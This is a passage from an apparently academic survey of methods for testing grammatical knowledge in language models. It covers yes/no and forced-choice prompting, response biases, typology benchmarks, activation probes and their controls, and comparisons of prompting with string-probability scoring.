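A yes/no test has a similar problem. If a model answers *yes* to 90% of the good sentences and 70% of the bad ones, it is right about 90% of the good sentences but only 30% of the bad ones. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, which here is 60%. A model that always answers *yes* gets 50%, whatever the proportion of good sentences in the test.

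Balanced accuracy prevents a bias from inflating the score but doesn't recover what the bias hides. For that, Ide and colleagues compare how strongly the model says *yes* to each sentence in a pair:

score(s) = P(yes | s) / (P(yes | s) + P(no | s)).

Suppose the score is 0.95 for *Every child has studied* and 0.80 for \**Every child have studied*. The model accepts both, so one verdict is wrong, but it ranks them correctly. With the 90% and 70% above, the model would give the same verdict on both sentences in 60% to 80% of the pairs. The scores could rank all of those pairs correctly or none of them, so comparing scores can provide much more information than the verdicts do. As with string probabilities, though, the comparison gives only a ranking.

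Studies appear to disagree about which design works best, but differences in scoring probably explain much of this. Hu and Levy scored yes/no answers by balanced accuracy and found that models did better on forced choice, at least if they performed above chance. Ide and colleagues instead compared how strongly models favoured *yes*. On BLiMP, this method beat forced choice by 3.5 to 8.2 points for five of six models. However, they presented each forced choice in only one order, so the results still reflected the models' preference for a particular label.

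*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* corrected for both biases in 17 chat models and found that forced choice generally did better. Pasternak's yes/no formula in that paper adds up log probabilities, but it always ranks two sentences in the same order as the formula above, so the yes/no scoring can't explain the difference from Ide and colleagues' result. The choice of sentences might explain it. Pasternak tested emphasis. For example, when asked whom Phil gave a book to, someone could answer *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR* or *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator*. Both are grammatical, but only the first fits the question. Seeing the two together makes it much clearer what the judgment is about, which is less necessary with an outright error like *Every child have studied*.

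Models differ in which answer they favour. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported a bias towards *yes* in grammaticality judgments in 2023, whereas Braun concluded that models lean towards *no* in English. He asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as yes/no questions. The change increased the answers equivalent to *no* by 31% to 203%. However, the option equivalent to *yes* always came first in the two-option version, so a preference for the first option could have caused some of the shift.

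A cleaner check using Braun's own counts suggests the opposite. He also asked the models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. A consistent respondent says *no* to exactly one of these questions, so half of all the answers should be *no*. The share was 35% to 40% for four of the models and 51% for GPT-4o, so most of them leaned towards *yes* on these questions, unless they misread the one about disagreeing.

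Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* that the leaning varies between models. They asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another, for instance whether it is probable that Savir will be at the party, given that he must be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose answer is *yes* minus accuracy on those whose answer is *no*, which would be 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 in the example above. The bias ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4. It was smaller in large commercial models, at +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7.

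Hasan and colleagues call the lower of a model's two accuracies its "competence floor". Only nine models had a floor above 50%, the level expected from guessing. The name is misleading, because a strong leaning toward one answer can give a fairly competent model a low floor. GPT-5.4-mini had a floor of 45.5%, but its two accuracies averaged 63%. The model with accuracies of 90% and 30% would have a floor of only 30% even if it ranked every pair correctly.

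### Wording, examples and reasoning

Small changes in wording usually matter little if the question stays simple. In the logic test, average accuracy on the five affirmative forms, such as *Is it true that* and *Does it follow that*, varied by only four points. Wording had a much larger effect in negative questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% correctly when the question contained *incorrect* or *invalid*, but 17.5% when it contained *not correct* or *not valid*. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

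A model answering at random would score around 50%, so results this low suggest that the models consistently interpreted the question another way. In everyday English, someone who thinks he will be there would naturally answer *yes* to *Is it not correct that he will be there?* Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but they score that *yes* as an error. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable readings of an awkward question.

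Ide and colleagues tried five wordings of each grammar prompt. On BLiMP, the standard deviation between wordings ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the model and design. On the yes/no comparison, their instruction-tuned Mixtral averaged 84.0% across wordings but scored 87.5% with the best one. A study that tries several prompts and reports only the best result will overstate how well a model does with an ordinary question.

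Examples in the prompt can show a model what the researcher means by "acceptable", but they can also teach it something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a template showing the answer format, with *C* as the sample answer. The first-token readout then gave C on about 85% of survey questions, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the template. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Examples for a grammar test should therefore include both verdicts and vary which label is correct.

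*Explain-then-Process* proposes a different kind of help, explaining the relevant grammatical rule before the model judges the sentence. This directs attention to the form but also changes the test. If a model succeeds only after the explanation, it has shown that it can apply a stated rule, which is weaker evidence that it had already learned the rule from ordinary text.

It is also unclear what a correct answer shows when a model reasons step by step first. The 2025 revision of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) tested four models on the kinds of problems that linguistics students solve: drawing tree diagrams, separating the readings of ambiguous sentences, identifying recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind) and working out rules of pronunciation from data. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The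 paper tentatively attributes this to the reasoning, but o1 was also a newer model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Reasoning might help a model by lifting a limit on its use of a rule it has already learned, as a pencil helps someone untangle Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students. It might also let the model retrieve a grammar book's account of the construction and apply it. A better score is consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for competence.

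### Facts about languages

Benchmarks with questions about whole languages show the role of recalled facts more clearly. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages, into multiple-choice questions. One question is whether a language uses the same word for *hand* and *arm*. GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, Llama-3.3-70B 26.5% and Gemma-3-27B 24.6%, while guessing would score 23.4%. Always choosing the most common answer for each feature would have scored 53.9%.

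GPT-4o did much better on languages with a large presence online. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, it answered 69.8% of the questions about English correctly and 25.4% of those about Maricopa, a Native American language. The figure for English is low for a model that writes the language almost without error, but some of the questions require more than knowledge of English. One is whether English has a small, average or large consonant inventory, which depends on how many consonants other languages have and on the atlas's cutoffs between these categories.

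Those models were already old when the benchmark came out, and newer ones do better on a related test. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) tested models on 195 languages in Grambank, another database of grammatical features. Given only a language's name, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 82.6% of the questions on 22 core features, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the most common value. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues chose features that can be inferred from sentences and have only two or three possible values.

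The main question was whether models could work out the grammar of an unnamed language from sentences with English translations. The models initially seemed to manage this, but they were apparently recognising the language and recalling facts about it. From 16 sentence pairs, they could name between 59% and 80% of the languages. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences hardly changed accuracy with up to 128 pairs.

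To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the letters of 127 languages with a cipher. The two open models they tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, now did better with correctly matched translations, but mostly when the hidden language had similar grammar to the language of the translations. With translations into Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma wrongly classified 74% of the languages without this order as verb-final, compared with 15% when it saw no translations. On 24 languages that none of the models could identify even without a cipher, neither open model did better than always choosing the most common value.

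Recall of this kind could also affect judgments of single sentences. Textbooks and websites explain verb agreement at length, often with examples like the one about the keys. A model asked about that sentence might draw on these explanations even if it does not follow the rule in its own writing. Prompting can therefore overstate as well as understate the knowledge behind a model's ordinary use of language.

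Asking a model to justify its answer doesn't reliably show how it reached that answer. In the tests without a cipher, 79% to 92% of the answers quoted at least one of the sentences provided. The models quoted just as often after the researchers had shuffled the translations, and GPT-5.6 Luna mentioned the mismatch in only 0.2% of its answers. Gemma matched an English word to words from an unrelated sentence, cited this as evidence, and still gave the right answer.

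## What does a probe of a model's activations measure?

Internal probing examines a model's activations rather than its stated judgments or explanations. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations which sentences are grammatical, the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differ in some regular way. It is hard to show that this difference has to do with grammar.

### Fitting a probe

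The researcher runs labeled sentences, such as the pairs in BLiMP, through the model, whose parameters stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so the researcher has to choose which layer and token to take the vector from.

To probe a model's judgment of a whole sentence, researchers usually use the activation at the last token, normally the full stop. In a model that processes text from left to right, only that token's activation can reflect the entire sentence. The full stop also has little meaning of its own. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a difference between true and false statements in the activations of Llama 2 models. When they used the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that all the statements ending in *China* were together whether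 or not they were true.

The best layer to probe is often somewhere in the middle of the model. In a 2026 study of grammaticality, Wang and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and chose layer 11 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B.

The researcher then fits a classifier on most of the sentences and tests it on the rest. A common choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation. It adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, then converts the total into a probability that the sentence is grammatical. Classifiers that rely on a weighted sum are called linear probes. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

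*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as the model. A low score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer or too simple a probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 blog post, makes a similar point about high scores. Researchers want to know whether a model has learned something, but a probe can only show whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract.

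### The mass-mean probe

One kind of linear probe needs no training beyond taking two averages. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used this method, called mass-mean probing, because so simple a probe can find only a simple pattern. They average the activations of the grammatical sentences to get μ₁ and those of the ungrammatical sentences to get μ₀, then subtract:

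θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The result, θ, is an arrow from the centre of the ungrammatical group to the centre of the grammatical group. To score a new sentence with activation x, the probe multiplies each number in θ by the matching number in x and adds up the products, written θᵀx. It predicts "grammatical" if the score is above 0. Zero is a sensible cut-off only if the activations are centred around it, so Li and Kim first subtract an average from each one. They compute this average separately for each final token, so that sentences ending in a question mark do not differ from the others just because of the question mark.

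Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the grammatical sentences average (1, 0.5) and the ungrammatical ones (−1, −0.5). Then θ = (2, 1). A new grammatical sentence with activation (0.5, −0.4) scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. If its ungrammatical partner has activation (0.3, −0.4), it scores 0.2, and the probe wrongly classifies it as grammatical too, but the grammatical sentence still scores higher. As with yes/no prompts, comparing scores within a pair can therefore give a higher accuracy than classifying each sentence separately.

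Logistic regression may find a different direction for the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a case in which a second property also affects the activations. Suppose that being grammatical raises only the first number, while being longer raises both numbers equally. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length and separates the groups well, so logistic regression will learn something close to that subtraction. The mass-mean arrow points along the first number only. It shows how the two groups differ on average, but it will misclassify some sentences because they are unusually long or short.

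Correcting the score to θᵀΣ⁻¹x can remove such interference when the test sentences resemble those used to fit the probe. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. Li and Kim used the uncorrected score, so their accuracies probably understate what a linear probe could achieve.

### Probes for sentence structure

Other probes are trained to recover the structure of a sentence, which linguists often draw as a tree linking each word to the word it depends on. In *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, the words *store* and *was* are next to each other but four links apart in the tree. *Chef* and *was* are one link apart, because the chef, not the store, was out of food.

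Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations. Their probe learns a matrix B that transforms the activations h of the words so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j.

The left side is the squared distance between the two words after the transformation. The researchers fit B on sentences that people have parsed. For a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and connect the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. They found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an older model, but not for simpler baselines.

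A structural probe does not test whether a sentence is grammatical. The blog post reports a test on a sentence with a singular subject and a plural verb, in which the probe still placed the two words close together. This makes sense because the verb has the same subject whether or not it agrees. A model needs something like this structure to apply the agreement rule, but it could have the structure without having the rule.

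Structural probes, too, can measure something other than their intended target. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many of the words in ordinary sentences with invented ones that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well. Across BERT, GPT-2 and a third model, the share of links between words that one type of probe identified fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. Hewitt and Manning's type of probe did slightly worse on GPT-2 than a rule that links every word to the next one. The probes had evidently been using the meanings of words, perhaps linking *dog* to *barks* partly because dogs bark. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the fault may lie in the probes.

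In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that probes of BERT and two models with 7 billion parameters were biased towards nearby words. Adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points when the two words were three positions apart. For very deeply nested structures, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations.

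The predictability of the words made little difference, which seems at odds with the results for invented words. This may be because unexpected real words, unlike invented ones, still have a meaning and a familiar part of speech.

### When the probe learns the task itself

With enough labelled examples, a probe may learn to do the task without using any linguistic knowledge encoded in the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example from part-of-speech tagging. A probe could memorise that the activation for *walk* goes with the label "verb", which would require only enough information to recognise the word.

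Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and applied it to every occurrence of the word, so *walk* might always be labelled a preposition. Since nothing about English predicts these labels, a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

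They applied the method to activations from ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, yet its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

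That explanation suggests a weakness in control tasks. They are supposed to measure the probe's capacity to memorise, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the tags from any activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has a single tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly someone could send the correct labels to a person who already has the activations. This accounts for how complex a probe has to be as well as how accurate it is. Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey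 of research on models' inner workings, presents them as the baseline for probes.

Control tasks are harder to apply to grammaticality, which is a property of sentences. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. Memorising the tag for *walk* helps a probe when the word appears again in the test, but memorising the label for a whole sentence normally doesn't help, because the test sentences are new.

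Li and Kim instead compare each probe with others fitted after randomly shuffling the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" among the fitting sentences. They test these shuffled probes on sentences with the correct labels. They repeat each experiment, usually 100 times, with different random samples. A probe counts as successful on a test set if its average accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes and at least five percentage points above it.

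If a probe does better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels, its success is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come from something other than grammar. Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and every property of the sentences, including their length and plausibility. If the grammatical sentences happened to be shorter, a probe that detected only length would also do better than one trained on shuffled labels.

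### Correlated properties and shared templates

The best way to tell which of two correlated properties a probe detects is to test it on cases where the correlation doesn't hold. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth and probability. Among plain statements about which country a city is in, the true ones tend to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.85 in the largest Llama 2 model. Adding *not* reverses the relationship, giving a correlation of −0.63. For example, the most probable country after *The city of Paris is not in* is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned probability from the plain statements would tend to get the negative ones wrong.

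Templates create a similar problem. The bad sentences in a BLiMP set may share a telltale feature, such as a particular word in a particular position. Held-out sentences from the set will have the same feature, so a probe can score well on them without detecting anything more general. It is much harder for a probe that relies on such a feature to score well on violations of a different rule. If a probe fitted on verb agreement errors also detects a misplaced *ever*, it has probably found something that the two kinds of error have in common.

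Li and Kim and Wang and colleagues both test probes on material unlike the sentences they were fitted on:

| | Li and Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters | 6 base models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters |
| Layer | the last | the best in preliminary tests, around the middle |
| Probe | mass-mean | logistic regression |
| Main fitting data | examples from linguistics articles and a textbook | sentences from newspapers and books, intact and damaged |

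In their first experiment, Li and Kim fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences from the *Linguistic Inquiry* collection and a syntax textbook, which illustrate many different rules. They then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. The probes' successes ranged from 9 sets (13.4%) for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. The probe for every other model succeeded on at least 27 sets, and probes for larger models generally succeeded on more.

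These success rates don't mean that the probes were highly accurate, since a probe with 56% accuracy could count as a success if the shuffled probes scored 50%. In a later experiment, five of the models with the strongest results averaged 66.6% on English sentences. That is clearly better than guessing, but the probes were still far from reliably separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

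Li and Kim then examined where in a sentence the difference appears. In 40 of the BLiMP sets, the bad sentence becomes ungrammatical at a known word, such as *likes* in \**These dogs likes to jump*. Probes fitted on the token just before this word did about as well as shuffled ones, with differences of up to about 2.6 points in either direction. Probes fitted on the word itself or on the full stop succeeded in all 25 models, although not on every set.

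In this experiment, the researchers also tested transfer between rules by fitting a probe on each of the 40 sets and evaluating it on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. With activations from the full stop, between 7.8% and 94.4% of the combinations succeeded, depending on the model. Leaving out combinations that involved the same kind of rule lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

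However, the probes were 6.6 points more accurate on the kind of rule they had been fitted on, and 14 points more accurate when the activations came from the critical word. Some of this advantage came from surface similarity, as accuracy was higher when the training and test sets had similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary. After Li and Kim controlled for these effects, accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled probes.

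The probe in the study by Wang and colleagues had to generalise further, because its fitting data contained no examples constructed by linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books and made a damaged copy of each where they could. They inserted or deleted up to five words, or scrambled five neighbouring ones. *What is his usual food, Nelly?*, for instance, became *What his , Nelly?*

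The labels are not perfect. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 original and 5,000 damaged sentences, it rejected about 6% of the originals and accepted about 6% of the damaged ones. Probes fitted to detect this crude damage still scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs, depending on the model. Real mistakes seldom look like random insertions, and the probes were not fitted on BLiMP's templates, so shared templates are unlikely to explain this accuracy.

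### Probability and plausibility

Damaged sentences, like most ungrammatical ones, are improbable, so the probes might be detecting low probability. To test this, Li and Kim fitted probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected only probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should score no better than chance on ordinary test sets. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some models it rose by up to 6.1.

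This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on the probability of the whole sentence, which depends largely on its length and choice of words. The probes might still detect a sharp drop in probability at one point, such as at *likes* after *These dogs*. Li and Kim's tests of plausibility partly address this, because a word that makes a sentence implausible is usually unexpected too.

The researchers assembled 26 sets of sentences that differ in properties other than grammar, including truth, the plausibility of events and how easy a sentence is to picture. Grammaticality probes succeeded on only 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when the researchers fitted and tested them on BLiMP sets. Probes fitted on the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar tests, so there is a small overlap between the two kinds of probe.

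Another test used SCaMP, a collection of minimal pairs in which each set has a plausible and an implausible version. Even the grammatical sentences in the implausible version are odd, so a probe fitted on plausible sentences should have had trouble telling them from the ungrammatical ones if it detected oddness in general. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average, and by 4.3 points in the worst case.

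Finally, Li and Kim removed the overlap directly by computing a mass-mean arrow φ for each of the other properties and subtracting the part of θ that points along φ. In the two-number example, θ is (2, 1). If φ is (0, 1), the part of θ along φ is (0, 1). Subtracting that leaves (2, 0), so the sentence at (0.5, −0.4) scores 1 instead of 0.6.

Subtracting these directions hardly affected the results, except in some of the smaller models. To check the method, Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes. The probes could then no longer tell the groups apart, so probes fitted on different rules must have relied largely on the same direction. Li and Kim conclude that this direction reflects grammaticality, with a minor contribution from general acceptability.

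Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing probe scores with string probabilities. The probes were substantially worse than probabilities at distinguishing sentences that differed only in plausibility, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*, which is desirable in a test of grammar. On BLiMP, the correlation between probe scores and average log probabilities was only 0.23 to 0.31.

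The activations do contain information about probability, since another linear probe could predict 51% to 73% of the variation in average log probability from them. Adding the log probability as an extra input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve its performance, which suggests that the activations already contained whatever was useful in the log probability.

### Transfer to other languages

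If a probe fitted on English also works in other languages, it can't be relying on particular English words. Li and Kim tested this with five models and sentences in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. They first confirmed that probes fitted and tested in the same language succeeded. Probes fitted on English succeeded about as often in these languages for the two Llama models, which were trained on text in many languages, but far less often for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

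The English probes of Wang and colleagues also worked on other languages, and they classified individual sentences better than probabilities did. On the Russian collection, where Gemma-2-9B's probabilities did slightly worse than chance, its probe reached an AUC of 0.65. On Swedish, the AUC was 0.66 for probabilities and 0.83 for the probe. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probabilities did better by two percentage points.

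Probes fitted on one of the other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 in the smallest Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that English may dominate the model's activations because it dominates the training text. The fitting data may also have contributed, because the researchers used a large collection of damaged sentences for English but existing grammar benchmarks for the other languages.

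### Comparison with probability scoring

The two studies give different impressions of how probes compare with string probabilities in English. Li and Kim measured the share of BLiMP pairs that each method ranked correctly. The probe's score ranged from 13.4 points below that of string probability to 6.89 points above it. The probe generally compared better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79 between its advantage and the logarithm of model size. When the probe classified sentences individually, it was usually less accurate than either method was at ranking pairs.

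Wang and colleagues found an advantage for the probe in all six models. The approximate ranges across models were:

| Test | Probe | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs ranked correctly | 80% to 88% | 75% to 79% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.54 |

Li and Kim attribute their lower accuracies to using a simpler probe and not searching for the best layer. Their smallest models also had far fewer parameters than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

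The probe's advantage was larger when the sentences stood alone. This fits Hu and colleagues' account of string probabilities, since a probe trained on many unrelated sentences can learn to ignore much of the variation due to their different messages. The probe is also trained on thousands of labelled examples, which probability scoring does not use. A higher probe score therefore shows that the activations contain useful information, but the two methods are not being compared on equal terms.

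Which method does better depends on the rule. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe ranked 91% of BLiMP pairs involving words like *ever* correctly, against 71% for probability. On ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader can recover, the probe scored 74% and probability 82%. Li and Kim also found that, across nearly all models, the probe did better on certain sets and probability on certain others. They recommend using the two together and argue that probability alone may underestimate the distinctions a model encodes.

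Wang and colleagues also compared probing with prompting on a smaller scale. They gave the same base models a few worked examples and asked for a yes or no answer. The probes were more accurate than prompting for every model and dataset. When prompted, the smaller models scored close to chance on BLiMP, possibly because they could not learn the task from the examples.

### Why grammaticality might have a direction

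Base models are trained without grammaticality labels, so it is not obvious why grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should separate along a single direction. Li and Kim consider an explanation that other researchers have proposed for the similar separation of true and false statements. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better by tracking which kind of text it is processing. The same might hold for grammar if texts with one mistake tend to contain more. Researchers could test this on Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are public.

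The training data also include discussions of grammar, such as language lessons and the BLiMP paper. Li and Kim avoided chat models partly for this reason, but base models will have been trained on some of the same material. A probe might therefore detect a distinction that a model learned partly from explicit teaching.

Li and Kim think their results settle whether language models can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and that researchers should now ask which distinctions models learn and how. The transfer between rules supports their conclusion for the larger models, although most models' activations did not reveal some kinds of error. It is less clear what makes an activation fall on the ungrammatical side. In many linguistic theories, an ungrammatical sentence is one for which the grammar provides no structure. Li and Kim suggest checking whether structural probes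 fail on the sentences that a grammaticality probe classifies as ungrammatical, which would connect the evidence from the two kinds of probe. Even then, finding a distinction in the activations would not establish that it affects which words the model produces.

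## Which gets more right, prompting or probability scoring?

In 2023, probability scoring nearly always got more right than prompting. In larger models, prompting has since matched it and sometimes done better. Part of that advantage, however, comes from instruction tuning, which can lower a model's accuracy under probability scoring while hardly changing its answers to questions.

### The first direct comparison

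Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* framed the question for later studies. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The first of their four experiments used next-word prediction, the task closest to what models learn in training, and each later experiment used a task further from it.

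| Experiment | What the model has to do | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023 |
| Word comparison | choose the likelier of two last words, as in *The archer released the arrow* or *interview* | 395 pairs |
| Sentence judgment | decide whether one sentence is good English | 345 pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP |
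| Sentence comparison | choose the better of two sentences | the same pairs |

In each experiment, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and used three kinds of prompt: a simple question, an instruction and a complex question. For word prediction, the simple question asks what word is most likely to come next and then gives the unfinished sentence, so the model's next token still continues that sentence. The instruction is similar but opens with *You are a helpful writing assistant*. The complex question gives the unfinished sentence first, then asks for the best next word and ends with *Answer:*, so other text separates the model's answer from the sentence it completes.

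Direct measurement almost always gave the best results. A few cases were exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given the instruction. The two GPT-3.5 models also did relatively well on word comparison with the complex question.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods favoured the same options to the same degree. For each pair, they calculated how much more probable the good option was than the bad one, both directly and through the prompt, and correlated the two differences across pairs. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved from predicting words to comparing sentences, and as the prompt moved from the simple question to the complex one. This is partly due to the design, since a prompt that ends with the unfinished sentence is almost the same measurement as the sentence without a prompt, so the two should agree closely.

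The sentence-judgment experiment favoured probability scoring for another reason. Probability scoring only had to rank the two sentences in a pair, while the prompted model had to answer *yes* or *no* correctly for each one, so a tendency to answer *yes* lowered only the prompting score. The sentence-comparison experiment was fairer because both methods had to choose between two sentences, but prompting was still generally less accurate.

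Hu and Levy argued that a failure on a prompt can't establish that a model lacks a grammatical pattern, but they did not reject prompting altogether. Researchers can use prompts to ask questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed. Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples, and they had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide those models' token probabilities.

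### Task demands and model size

Developmental psychologists have long had a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. Task demands are challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Turning sums into a story, for example, adds a demand on reading to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

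Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would hurt weak models most, so the gap between a more demanding test and a less demanding one should narrow as models improve. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in four domains:

| Domain | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Number patterns | write the missing digits | compare the probabilities of listed answers |
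| Trick questions | write the answer | compare the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one |
| Last word of a passage | answer a question about what comes next | measure the probability of the word |
| Grammar | say which of two sentences is more correct | compare the probabilities of the sentences |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The grammar test included 650 pairs from BLiMP, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders when prompting the models.

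Most of the gaps are measured in log odds. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 60% means 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so the gap is about 1.8. This scale stretches differences near 100%, so a gap is less likely to appear to narrow merely because both scores are approaching the maximum.

The gap narrowed with model size in three of the four domains. It did not narrow on the trick questions, where larger models did not generally do better because they strongly favoured the tempting answers. The evidence of narrowing was fairly weak for grammar (p = 0.046). In the Pythia and OLMo families, the gap hardly changed because prompted accuracy stayed close to 50% at every size tested. Hu and Frank suggest that the gap in these families might start to narrow only in larger models.

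They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. Its direct predictions of the last word soon stopped improving much, while its answers to the question about that word kept improving. Differences in size or design can't explain this result, because it comes from a single model. They could not repeat the test for grammar, because even the fully trained model did poorly when prompted.

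Task demands can explain why prompting catches up with probability scoring, but not why it would overtake it. If a prompt tests the same knowledge as the probabilities and adds some obstacles, a model that overcomes every obstacle should do equally well on both. Prompting can do better only if it draws on something the probabilities don't reflect, or if probability scoring has obstacles of its own.

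### Prompting moves ahead

Prompting has overtaken probability scoring in several studies. Song and colleagues found that probability scoring was more accurate in open models below 70 billion parameters and prompting in models of that size or larger. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide and colleagues also compared their yes/no method with plain sentence probabilities on BLiMP. The yes/no method won in five of six models:

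| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/no comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 77.1% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, base | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, tuned | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2-57B, base | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2-57B, tuned | 79.7% | 86.8% |

The two best results slightly exceed BLiMP's human baseline of 88.6%. The results for Qwen2 also show that a model doesn't need instruction tuning to do better when prompted.

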